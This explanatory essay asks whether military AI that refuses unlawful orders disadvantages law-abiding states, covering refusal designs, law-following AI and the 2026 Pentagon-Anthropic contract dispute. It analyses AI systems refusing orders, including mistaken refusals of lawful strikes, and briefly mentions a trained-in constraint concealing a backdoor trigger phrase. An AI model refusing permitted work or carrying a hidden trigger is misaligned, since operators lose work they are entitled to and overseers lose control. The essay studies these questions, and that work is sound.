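# Does Military AI That Refuses Unlawful Orders Put Law-Abiding States at a Disadvantage?

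## What does it mean for a military AI system to refuse an order?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sift intelligence, suggest targets and steer weapons, and these systems are taking over work once done by people under orders. The law of war (also called international humanitarian law), the international rules on how force may be used in armed conflict, requires soldiers to refuse the most plainly illegal orders, but software has no such duty. Some lawyers want military AI to refuse such orders too. A refusal-capable system is a military AI system that can decline, halt or send back an order it classifies as unlawful. An unrestricted system carries out any order from an authorised user. Critics object that a state with refusal-capable systems gives an advantage to a rival whose systems obey every order. How far that objection holds depends first on what the system refuses and what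 happens afterwards.

### The rules on attack

The three main duties that govern attacks appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* (2021), by the legal scholars Grimal and Pollard, bases its proposal for "robot refusal" on these duties.

Distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military objectives and to aim only at military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A lawful attack can therefore kill civilians. The law provides no common unit for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and opposing sides seldom agree on the result.

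Article 57 covers the precautions required before an attack. Whoever plans or decides on the attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or keep it as low as possible. "Feasible" means practically possible at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs. Grimal and Pollard imagine an infantryman with two grenades, one of which can assess the danger to civilians before it detonates. He may want to save that one for the crowded district ahead, and a rule that made him use it at the first opportunity would lead to more civilian deaths later.

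The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross treats proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds every state. National manuals still word these duties differently. Germany's requires commanders to verify the military nature of each objective, while US naval doctrine calls for "reasonable" precautions.

### The soldier's duty to refuse

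Soldiers must ordinarily obey orders, and in Britain disobeying a lawful command can bring up to ten years in prison. But they also have a customary duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, meaning one so plainly illegal that a soldier of ordinary sense must refuse it. Canada's code of conduct describes it as one that "shocks the conscience of every reasonable, right-thinking person", and gives beating a detainee as an example. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot plead that he was only obeying. The threshold is high because soldiers are not lawyers, and an army could not function if everyone ran a full legal review of every instruction.

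The United States keeps close to that minimum. Obedience is a defence at a US court-martial unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. German doctrine covers many more orders. German soldiers should not execute an order that violates their own or a third party's human dignity, that has no service-related purpose, or that they could not reasonably be expected to carry out in the situation.

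Two cases from the Iraq war show how much national rules on refusing orders can differ. First Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006 because he thought the war was illegal. US courts refused to consider this argument, and he left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on a NATO software project that might have supported the same war. Germany's Federal Administrative Court acquitted him in 2005 on the basis of his constitutional freedom of conscience.

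The contrast is real but less relevant to AI than it seems. Both men objected to the war itself, whose legality is a separate question from the legality of a particular strike. An order to shoot prisoners would not be binding under either country's rule. The additional provisions in the German rule also protect the person who receives the order. Grimal and Pollard list three reasons a soldier might refuse (to prevent a wrong, to follow conscience, to avoid harm to himself) and concede that only the first applies to a machine. They leave human dignity out of their design because nobody has defined it in a form a programmer could use.

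A dispute about the threshold for refusal does carry over from soldiers to machines. If the law excuses soldiers from spotting subtle illegality because they lack legal training and time, the excuse looks weaker for a machine that holds the whole law of war in memory. Grimal and Pollard therefore want such a machine to operate as a military lawyer would. But a machine that refuses on subtler grounds will refuse more often, and will also be wrong more often because lawyers themselves disagree about the subtler cases.

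### Law-following AI

The general idea behind refusal-capable systems goes by the name of law-following AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, apply it to AI agents, by which they mean systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent serves its user loyally but refuses to break the law for him. They call an agent with the loyalty and without the limit an "AI henchman". (Treaty-following AI, a narrower relative, would refuse whatever breaks a named treaty.)

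The case for building AI agents to refuse unlawful orders starts with the fact that they cannot be imprisoned for obeying them. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, borrow a hypothetical from Justice Sonia Sotomayor in which a US president orders SEAL Team Six, a navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could fear prison if they obeyed. If AI agents took their place, that check on the president would be gone unless the designers had built in refusal. The proposal also has an old precedent in the law of agency, which, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) recounts, assumes that agents keep an independent duty to obey the law, so that the people they act for cannot profit by pushing harm onto others.

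Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this approach is outdated, since current models can read statutes in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. The law today binds persons, so strictly speaking an AI agent cannot break it. The paper proposes making agents "legal actors" that have duties but no rights. It leaves many questions open, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should act when the law is unclear.

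Crimes that require a guilty mind are harder still. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent do not transfer to machines in any simple way. This may matter less than it appears for a system that checks orders, because software can test whether a strike would hit a hospital without anyone deciding whether software can intend to hit one.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan focus mainly on domestic power, such as surveillance, prosecution and prisons. On a battlefield, the law of war applies, and much of it depends on facts that are uncertain when decisions are made.

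### Three things that pass for refusal

If an officer asks a targeting system for a strike plan and gets none, the system may have refused because the strike would break the law of war, for example by hitting a working hospital.

A military AI system may also refuse an order because the model's provider has ruled out that use. The provider's limits may forbid things the law allows. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes dealings between people and AI as "layered", because the provider is a third party that shapes what the system will do for its user. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, involved such limits.

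A system may also refuse a lawful order by mistake. Such a false refusal can come from bad sensor data or from misreading the law or the order. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) notes that even a machine with no autonomy, which cannot disobey on purpose, may look rebellious to an onlooker when it misinterprets an instruction. Grimal and Pollard's favourite comparison for benign refusal is the anti-stall system that corrects a pilot's error, but they concede in a footnote that a malfunctioning anti-stall system led to the grounding of Boeing's entire 737 Max fleet in 2019.

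Only the hospital case involves refusal-capable AI in the strict sense. The distinction matters when estimating military disadvantage, because a defence ministry can remove a vendor limit by renegotiating or changing supplier without changing its duties under the law of war. No state wants false refusals, but any system that refuses unlawful orders will produce some, so the estimate for refusal-capable AI should include them.

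### How a system refuses, and where

A military AI system can refuse an order by blocking it outright or by pausing and referring it to a human, who then decides. It can also warn the commander but leave the order standing. This is a borderline case of refusal, because a determined commander can still have the order carried out after a few seconds' delay.

Mirsky models refusal on the guide dog, which will not step forward when its handler has not noticed a car. She and Peter Stone break this "intelligent disobedience" into five steps. The agent holds a standing goal (keep the handler safe), takes in the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks that plan against both the goal and the instruction, and resolves any conflict by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if it must, overriding the instruction. The step of inferring the plan is easy to overlook in a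 military setting. A guide robot might be able to make the next turn safely but recognise that the route ends at a crossing its handler cannot manage. Similarly, an order to move a drone may be harmless by itself but unlawful as part of the strike it prepares, and a system that checks orders one at a time would miss this.

Designers can also choose where to put the refusal. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan would train the model itself to refuse, so that the reluctance stays with the model wherever someone installs it. They warn, though, that a trained-in constraint might hide a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that switches it off. A second option is separate software that screens orders before they reach the weapon or the unit. This is easier to inspect than a model's training, and presumably easier for its owner to remove.

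The last place a refusal can happen is in the weapon's own controls. Grimal and Pollard describe a missile that makes a final check and withdraws or destroys itself if it detects that its target is next to a hospital. The opposite extreme is the anti-personnel mine, which explodes when enough weight lands on it and cannot do otherwise.

### Grimal and Pollard's test

The most detailed design for military refusal is Grimal and Pollard's "robot rules of engagement", which splits the process into stages that each require a separate determination.

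System 1 authenticates the order. For a pilot, logging in at the start of a shift might be enough. System 2 then runs three checks in a continuous loop: whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. System 3 compares the order with the wider law, including treaties and human rights law, and with the state's own military manuals and rules of engagement, the directives on when its forces may fight. It also checks for signs that the order-giver is acting out of revenge or fear. If the order passes, System 4B lets it proceed and repeats the checks for as long as necessary. If it fails at any stage, System 4A refuses in one of three ways. In a passive refusal, it tells the order-giver what is wrong and allows a similar order to follow. In an active refusal, it rejects the order but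 still allows similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and sets up safeguards against any repeat.

In their air-combat example, a pilot decides to fire on an enemy aircraft. Bad weather keeps the pilot from seeing that falling debris would endanger troops or civilians below, but the system knows. Passive or active refusal would be appropriate, though they allow that in a dogfight there may be no time for System 3. The design exists only on paper, but they conjecture that such a test might have stopped the USS Vincennes from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988 by picking up the signal that identified the aircraft.

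Two features of the test are questionable. System 2 must assign numbers to human lives and military advantage, which Grimal and Pollard themselves call somewhat controversial, and the choice of number could cause a false refusal or a wrongful approval that is hard to notice. System 3 goes beyond the law, because rules of engagement are often stricter than the law of war and Grimal and Pollard would have the machine reject even a lawful order if it shows signs of human error. A state that adopted the whole test would be held back by a good deal of caution that the law does not require.

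Their hardest case is a nuclear launch. Two nuclear powers are at war, and the president of one authorises a strike. The order goes through strategic command to a submarine commander and to a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. The codes are genuine, so the order passes System 1. The target could be a military installation, so the order may pass the distinction check too. Proportionality doesn't automatically rule out the strike either, because the International Court of Justice, in its 1996 advisory opinion, did not find that nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance.

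The order might fail the precautions check. If another weapon could achieve much the same result, Grimal and Pollard would have the system intercept the launch, at least until more information arrives. They think a machine that followed only the narrow American rule would probably allow it. Colangelo (2018), however, argues that an order to use nuclear weapons near civilians may be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve the same or similar military objectives, in which case even the narrow rule would cover it.

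When the system suspects that someone has altered an order or given it maliciously, preventative refusal seems the natural response, but Grimal and Pollard doubt that states would ever install it in a nuclear force. They settle instead on passive refusal, "a word of caution, as opposed to an absolute rebuttal", which leaves strategic decisions with humans and acts on the commander rather like a gut feeling. This is hard to reconcile with the interception they recommended a few pages earlier. It reflects a judgement about what governments will accept and has little to do with law, since the duty to disobey is no weaker when the weapon is more powerful. And if communications are down, the system can warn only the submarine commander, whose training, by their own account, has centred on strict obedience.

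### What a law-abiding state is

In this debate, a law-abiding state is one that accepts the law of war as binding and tries to enforce it on its own forces. Compliance depends heavily on the state's own efforts because outside enforcement is weak. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the general mechanisms for sanctioning violations as inherently insufficient in armed conflict, and notes that enforcement among sovereign states falls largely to the injured state and whoever chooses to support it.

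A state can be called law-abiding even if it sometimes breaks the law. Under George W. Bush, for example, the US government narrowed its definition of torture to justify cruel interrogations it had already carried out. A law-abiding state may also fight unjust wars or reject some of the limits its software suppliers would like.

Grimal and Pollard apply their design to the torture episode, in which an order arrives to get information "by any means necessary" and national doctrine permits torture. They conclude that the machine must refuse, because treaties outrank military manuals. But they also expect each state to adapt the test for refusal to its own practice. A government that has persuaded itself of a convenient reading of the law can program that reading into its machines, which will then obey orders they were supposed to refuse.

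## What is the argument that refusal helps the other side?

A government that distrusts machines that can refuse orders can build them without that ability, which is simpler than programming its own reading of the law into them. The usual justification is that an enemy whose systems obey every order will act faster, strike more targets and win.

Most published versions of this argument are about ethics codes, limits set by software companies, or weapons that fire without human approval, rather than systems that can refuse orders. To apply to refusal itself, the argument needs four premises.

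1. Refusal costs a military something in combat: time, targets or reliability.
2. Rival states will not accept the same restraint.
3. The loss is large enough to weaken deterrence or change the outcome of a war.
4. Nothing the state gains from restraint makes up for the loss.

The argument that refusal helps the other side assumes that refusal reduces a military's effectiveness and that rivals don't adopt it too. Even then, the disadvantage could be trivial. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, observes that war rewards even marginal operational advantages, which explains why officers worry about small losses. But an army can lose the chance to strike a few targets a week and still deter its enemy, so the claim that refusal endangers the state also assumes that the disadvantage is large enough to do so. The advice to give refusal up further assumes that nothing compensates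 for the disadvantage, since a state might accept a real military loss in return for willing allies or public support.

Someone could accept all four premises and still think that a machine should refuse certain orders, however great the military disadvantage. That person would take the argument only as an account of the disadvantage.

### The Pentagon's worry about delegation, 2015–2017

Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, predicted in a December 2015 speech, published as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, that authoritarian regimes would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link. He cited the Soviet Union's plan to completely automate its network of sensors and guided weapons, and quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who expected a fully robotic unit capable of independent operations.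 Another reason, Work said at a public event in March 2016, according to the NZ Herald, is that weapons that act alone let a handful of leaders keep the power to act for themselves.

Work did not conclude that the United States should loosen its own rules. In the 2015 speech he called American personnel the country's advantage, though he would not promise that it would last. In 2016 he ruled out giving machines lethal authority and allowed delegation only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), an AFP report, says he added that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" would force the United States to decide how best to compete. *The Terminator Dilemma*, Scharre's slides on autonomous weapons, includes a question Work asked the same year: what should the country do if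 its competitors' "Terminators" decide faster, even if they decide badly?

General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stated the premise about rivals plainly. He thought the world should examine laws that might constrain such weapons but expected that "there will be violators", the Washington Examiner's *'Terminator conundrum'* (2016) reported. But he also described the human decision to strike as a very bright line that Americans were determined not to cross. The same week, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, told it to expect adversaries to let machines make lethal decisions.

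Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) describes a speech to an Army conference in which Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, came closest to making the whole argument. Kendall said that Americans take care not to kill innocent civilians, and that an adversary who worries less about this can decide more quickly. He had recently seen an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed at the source, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. He said that automating that last step would take "nothing" and that other countries would do it. He feared that rivals with comparable technology would be "much more ruthless" in using it, which might put the United States at a "fundamental disadvantage".

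Three Army leaders disagreed with Kendall the same day. Patrick Murphy, the Army's under-secretary, said the service would not compromise on protecting civilians, and General Dennis Via pointed out that the rules of war still applied. General David Perkins said that even weapons with far more autonomy would go through the same processes the Army uses to limit harm to bystanders, though he admitted that these are lengthy. A Pentagon spokesman then wrote that Kendall had never suggested changing American policies or values and had only described a possible disadvantage.

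Selva faced the same argument at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017. Senator Gary Peters told him that adversaries often ignore the moral issues Americans consider every day, and asked about Russian work on AI targeting. Selva wanted to keep humans in the decision to kill, "because we take our values to war" and because the law already requires proportionate and discriminate action. He added that the United States should study the rival technology to find and exploit its weaknesses. Breaking Defense's *VCJCS Selva Says US Must Not Let Robots Decide Who Dies* (2017) reported that Selva had called Kendall's argument "very compelling", but according to the transcript he had used the phrase a few minutes earlier, about what AI could add to the speed and accuracy of command.

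The officials who made the warning famous believed that rivals would delegate more, and Kendall thought this might matter a great deal, but none of them publicly proposed giving up the limits.

### Ethics as a liability

Later commentators have gone further, though they disagree more than their headlines suggest. In The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Prepared for Lethal Robotic Weapons Systems Unconstrained by Ethics?*, defence editor Kris Osborn warns that US forces could be at a disadvantage against AI weapons built without moral limits. But he quotes Lieutenant General Michael Groen, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, who held nearly the opposite view. Groen said that building in ethical principles from the start gains "tempo and speed and capability", and pointed to a partnership of sixteen nations working from the same principles. He was claiming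 that restraint brings benefits, but he offered no measurement to support this.

In *Beyond Belief*, an essay for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue for "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently. They contend that moral objections should not limit its development, partly because such objections have a poor record of stopping new weapons. They think governments do better at regulating a technology after it has spread, especially when both sides have it.

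In International Policy Digest, the technology consultant James Carlini applies the argument to ethics codes. He calls universal acceptance of such codes a fantasy. If one side limits its AI and the other doesn't, he writes, the first side loses tempo and risks losing deterrence, and its ethics become "a liability, not a virtue". His argument contains all four premises. Yet he advises against abandoning ethics altogether and would keep it as one organising principle among several.

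Stewart Webb asks in The Defence Report (2026) how a Western military's "ethical AI" can compete with an opponent's AI that lacks its limitations. In his hypothetical, a Western drone must get authorisation before it strikes a vehicle, so that someone can confirm it is a troop transport and not an ambulance. The opposing system attacks anything that moves inside a set area. Webb proposes that Western forces get better at predicting such attacks and defending against them, at some organisational strain, but not that they copy the opponent.

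Scharre recounts in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that by 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI models without company-imposed guardrails so it could stay ahead of competitors. But he considers it a fallacy to blame ethics policies for holding back adoption. He attributes the delay to slow bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military cultures that resist change.

### Dropping refusal, or keeping it on conditions

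The strong version of the argument is that a state should build only unrestricted systems. This conclusion follows only if every premise holds for every type of system. A large loss in air combat, for example, would not justify removing refusal from a system that plans strikes days ahead. Hill and Gerras come closest to this position, but the moral limits they want to remove are those on developing AI that makes lethal decisions independently, and such an AI could still refuse to bomb a hospital.

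The weak version of the argument would keep refusal only where it causes little disadvantage or where rivals' systems also refuse. Work's remark about deciding how to compete is an early, cautious expression of a similar view. The weak version is easier to defend because the answer may differ from one system to another, but its defenders must supply evidence for each system. To apply the first condition, they have to measure the disadvantage for each weapon, and to apply the second, they need a way to find out what a rival's software will refuse.

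Making refusal depend on the enemy's behaviour also raises a legal difficulty. For the most part, the law of war binds a state whether or not its enemy complies. No general rule obliges a government to install refusal software, so it could say without contradiction that it will do so only if its rival does. It could not say the same about obeying the law. If the software was its main safeguard against unlawful strikes, making installation conditional on the rival would be hard to distinguish from making obedience to the law conditional too.

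### Unlawful orders, slow approval and vendor limits

Much of the apparent support for this argument concerns restraints other than refusing unlawful orders. Kendall's tank lost time because it waited for a person. A tank that could refuse unlawful orders could return fire without waiting for anyone and hold back only if, say, an ambulance stood in the way. Any delay would come from running that check, which does not depend on human reaction time. Even the human-approval rule is looser than critics suggest. Osborn writes that a person must always be in the loop, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says the American requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment", which could allow weapons that select targets themselves.

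Kendall's remark about civilians is more relevant to refusal, because checking who is near a target takes time whether a person or a program does it. But part of that care is voluntary. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) explains that AI used by the US military must already meet its legal obligations, and that the Pentagon's ethical principles may restrict it further. Carlini's main historical example, the tight American rules of engagement in Vietnam, is also a policy limit, which a state could relax without changing its legal duties. Carlini also claims that the Geneva Conventions don't cover AI-enabled systems, but the rules on distinction and proportionality apply to an attack whatever technology carries it out.

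Vendor limits are different from refusals of unlawful orders. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of US citizens. Neither limit depends on whether an order is lawful. An autonomous strike on a column of tanks in open desert, for example, could comply fully with the law of war. If such a limit keeps the military from striking useful targets, that is evidence about the terms of one contract.

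The premise about rivals also combines two claims, one about delegating lethal decisions to machines and one about breaking the law. Work and Selva were discussing the first. A state could delegate those decisions and still have the machines check every strike against the law, and a state that kept humans in control of every strike could still order massacres. Webb's evidence concerns lawbreaking. He describes Russian soldiers hunting civilians in Kherson with drones, and reports over 200 killed and more than 2,000 wounded by late 2025. Russia's willingness to break the law on that scale makes it unlikely to install software that would prevent it. But by Webb's account a drone operator in Ukraine still flies one drone at a time, so these attacks did not require unrestricted AI.

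In March 2026, China's defence ministry said that weapons "must be put under human control" and accused the United States of eroding restraint in war, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. The statement comes from an interested party and doesn't show what Chinese systems do. It does mean that each government can cite the other as the reason restraint is too risky.

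### Does blocking unlawful orders take anything away?

A law-abiding state has already given up unlawful attacks, so a machine that blocks them would remove an option the state had renounced. The argument would then fail at its first premise. *Autonomous refusal in lethal weapons* notes that the ability to refuse seems uncontroversial at first, and that many people have implicitly endorsed it by asking for failsafes and self-destruct features. Amnesty International opposes autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that they cannot refuse an illegal order.

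The law also leaves armies wide freedom. Sullivan reports that AI tools helped Israel's military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. He argues that because the law requires proportionality for each strike separately, total civilian deaths could rise sharply even if every strike were lawful. A system that refused only unlawful orders would not have capped the number of targets.

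One argument is that law-abiding states do sometimes give unlawful orders, so a machine that refused them would take away an option these states use in practice. An article in Lawfare discusses a reported instruction by US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth which, if he gave it, could only have meant giving no quarter to survivors, which the law of war forbids. Whether losing such an option is a military disadvantage is partly a question of values, but a government that says it obeys the law can hardly complain about the loss in public.

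The stronger reply is that the machine may also block lawful orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that commanders issue 1,000 strike orders, 10 of them unlawful, and that a system refuses 9 of those 10 along with 2 per cent of the lawful orders, or about 20. Roughly two in three of its refusals would then be mistakes. If only one of the 1,000 orders were unlawful, the system would still refuse about 20 lawful ones, and about 95 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. The more faithfully a state already obeys the law, the larger the share of refusals that are mistaken, so the objection's own premise that the state obeys the law counts against it. In both cases, though, the state would lose the same 2 per cent of lawful strikes, or fewer if a commander can quickly reinstate them.

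An error rate of 2 per cent may be optimistic. Webb describes Russian troops in Ukraine travelling in civilian cars and on motorbikes and scooters, so a system that spared every vehicle that looked civilian would spare many lawful targets. The legal standard is uncertain too. The *Lawfare* article argues that what makes an order unlawful is less clear than politicians claim, and calls on Congress to spell out when an order is unlawful and what a soldier should do when in doubt.

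Nohle (2026), in *Reforming Military Obedience*, considers a similar fear about soldiers, that a wider legal right to refuse orders would weaken a country's defence. She answers that soldiers fight mainly out of regard for their comrades and superiors, and that people tend to err towards obedience even when no law compels them. Neither answer applies to software, which has no comrades and whose tendency to obey depends on where its designers set the threshold for refusal. They could make it refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, which soldiers must also refuse. It would then rarely refuse lawful orders, but it would also approve a strike on a car that might hold either soldiers or a family.

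## What did the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic test?

In 2026 the US government had to defend in court its claim that Anthropic, the supplier of the Claude models, put operations at risk by placing limits on military AI. The dispute produced documents and sworn statements that judges could examine, which the earlier warnings lacked. Two courts reached opposite results. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave the fullest account of the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

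### The clause and the two exceptions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for this work. Military users could analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude, but could not use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that kill without a person's approval). The Pentagon did not treat these restrictions as a security risk at the time, and after 18 months of vetting it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while they were in force.

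In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, then made the demand general policy. In his Artificial Intelligence Strategy of 9 January 2026, he told officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The instruction appears in a subsection on "responsible AI" headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Under that clause, the law is the only limit on what the military may do with a model, and the military's own lawyers would normally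 decide what the law allows.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under-secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic's position on surveillance was that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

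### The break

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who attended, and whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

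Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. His department later conceded that he had no legal authority to impose that ban on contractors.

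Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael, whose memo had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat to national security, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

The Pentagon also kept using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported US operations in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed. This second-hand account gives no detail about the tasks. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans made the final decisions. If that describes Claude's work, that work stayed within Anthropic's ban on autonomous killing.

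### The companies that said yes

As the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own deal to supply the department. Under Hegseth's January instruction, any such contract should include the "any lawful use" clause. The deal was also said to include a "safety layer", a phrase from a memo that Amodei reportedly sent to his staff on 27 February and that The Information, a technology news site, published. He dismissed the layer as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about the terms. Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his description is weak evidence of the contract's terms.

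Judge Lin's order does not explain how the layer works or what happens if OpenAI's model declines a task. This matters because a company can accept "all lawful uses" on paper and still train its model to refuse certain requests. If OpenAI's deal lets it keep such refusals in place, the deal would bring the Pentagon closer to a refusal-capable system than Anthropic's contract did.

### Two laws and two rulings

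Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under one of the two laws. The other case went to Judge Lin in California.

The judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In that first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the Pentagon had never before applied the label to a domestic company, and that the label is meant mainly for foreign intelligence agencies, terrorists and other hostile actors. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not blacklist Anthropic.

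The D.C. Circuit, by contrast, ruled against Anthropic at each stage. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court management of the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinions at length.

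The courts disagreed partly because they applied laws with different wording. Judge Lin applied a 2010 law on the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system or "maliciously" add unwanted functions to it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The D.C. Circuit applied a 2018 law on the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on what the company does. He said his court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law.

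The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. The D.C. Circuit majority found that Anthropic was excluded for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. On that reading, the case was about the limits, so the September ruling is more relevant to whether such limits endanger a military.

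Neither result is final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed against the March order, and the appeals court paused that appeal to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

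### The case against a supplier's veto

Officers who build a plan around a tool need to know that it will work when they use it. In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought its limits had been crossed. He later added that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call it in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have to wait for the company to respond.

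The D.C. Circuit majority's version of the worry is harder to answer because the judges did not rest their ruling on a remote "kill switch", which Anthropic said it did not have. They pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, when he said that AI three months later would be "totally different from the AI of today", as quoted in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that needs new models therefore also depends on its supplier's decisions about how to train them.

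There is also a democratic argument that voters can remove a president who fights badly or unlawfully, but cannot remove a company's executives. Hegseth put it more harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

Judge Lin's findings considerably weaken the first of these arguments. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before it goes into service, and the Pentagon decides when to install a replacement. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so any danger from opacity applies equally to the suppliers that accepted the clause. However, testing will not catch every odd response, and an army that keeps an old model to avoid surprises in the new one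 will fall behind. The majority's point about future versions therefore still holds, but it applies to AI bought from any supplier.

The court's docket lists a brief supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and another from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity.

### The case for limits beyond the law

Anthropic's best argument is that many uses of AI are lawful only because nobody has yet made a rule against them. Surveillance is the clearer example. A government might be able to legally obtain thousands of scattered records about a person because lawmakers assumed no one would have time to put them together. A model can combine such records for a whole population. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this too, and Amodei argued that users might end up collecting more about Americans than they intended.

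The gap between the law and Anthropic's terms is narrower for weapons. A fully autonomous strike can be lawful, but a commander who knew that a model could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians would have trouble reconciling its use in a town with the duty to take precautions. Anthropic made this exception because it thought Claude was not good enough yet, a practical warning like a manufacturer's load limit for a crane. The Pentagon could reply that its own testers should decide when a weapon is ready, since they know the mission and the maker does not.

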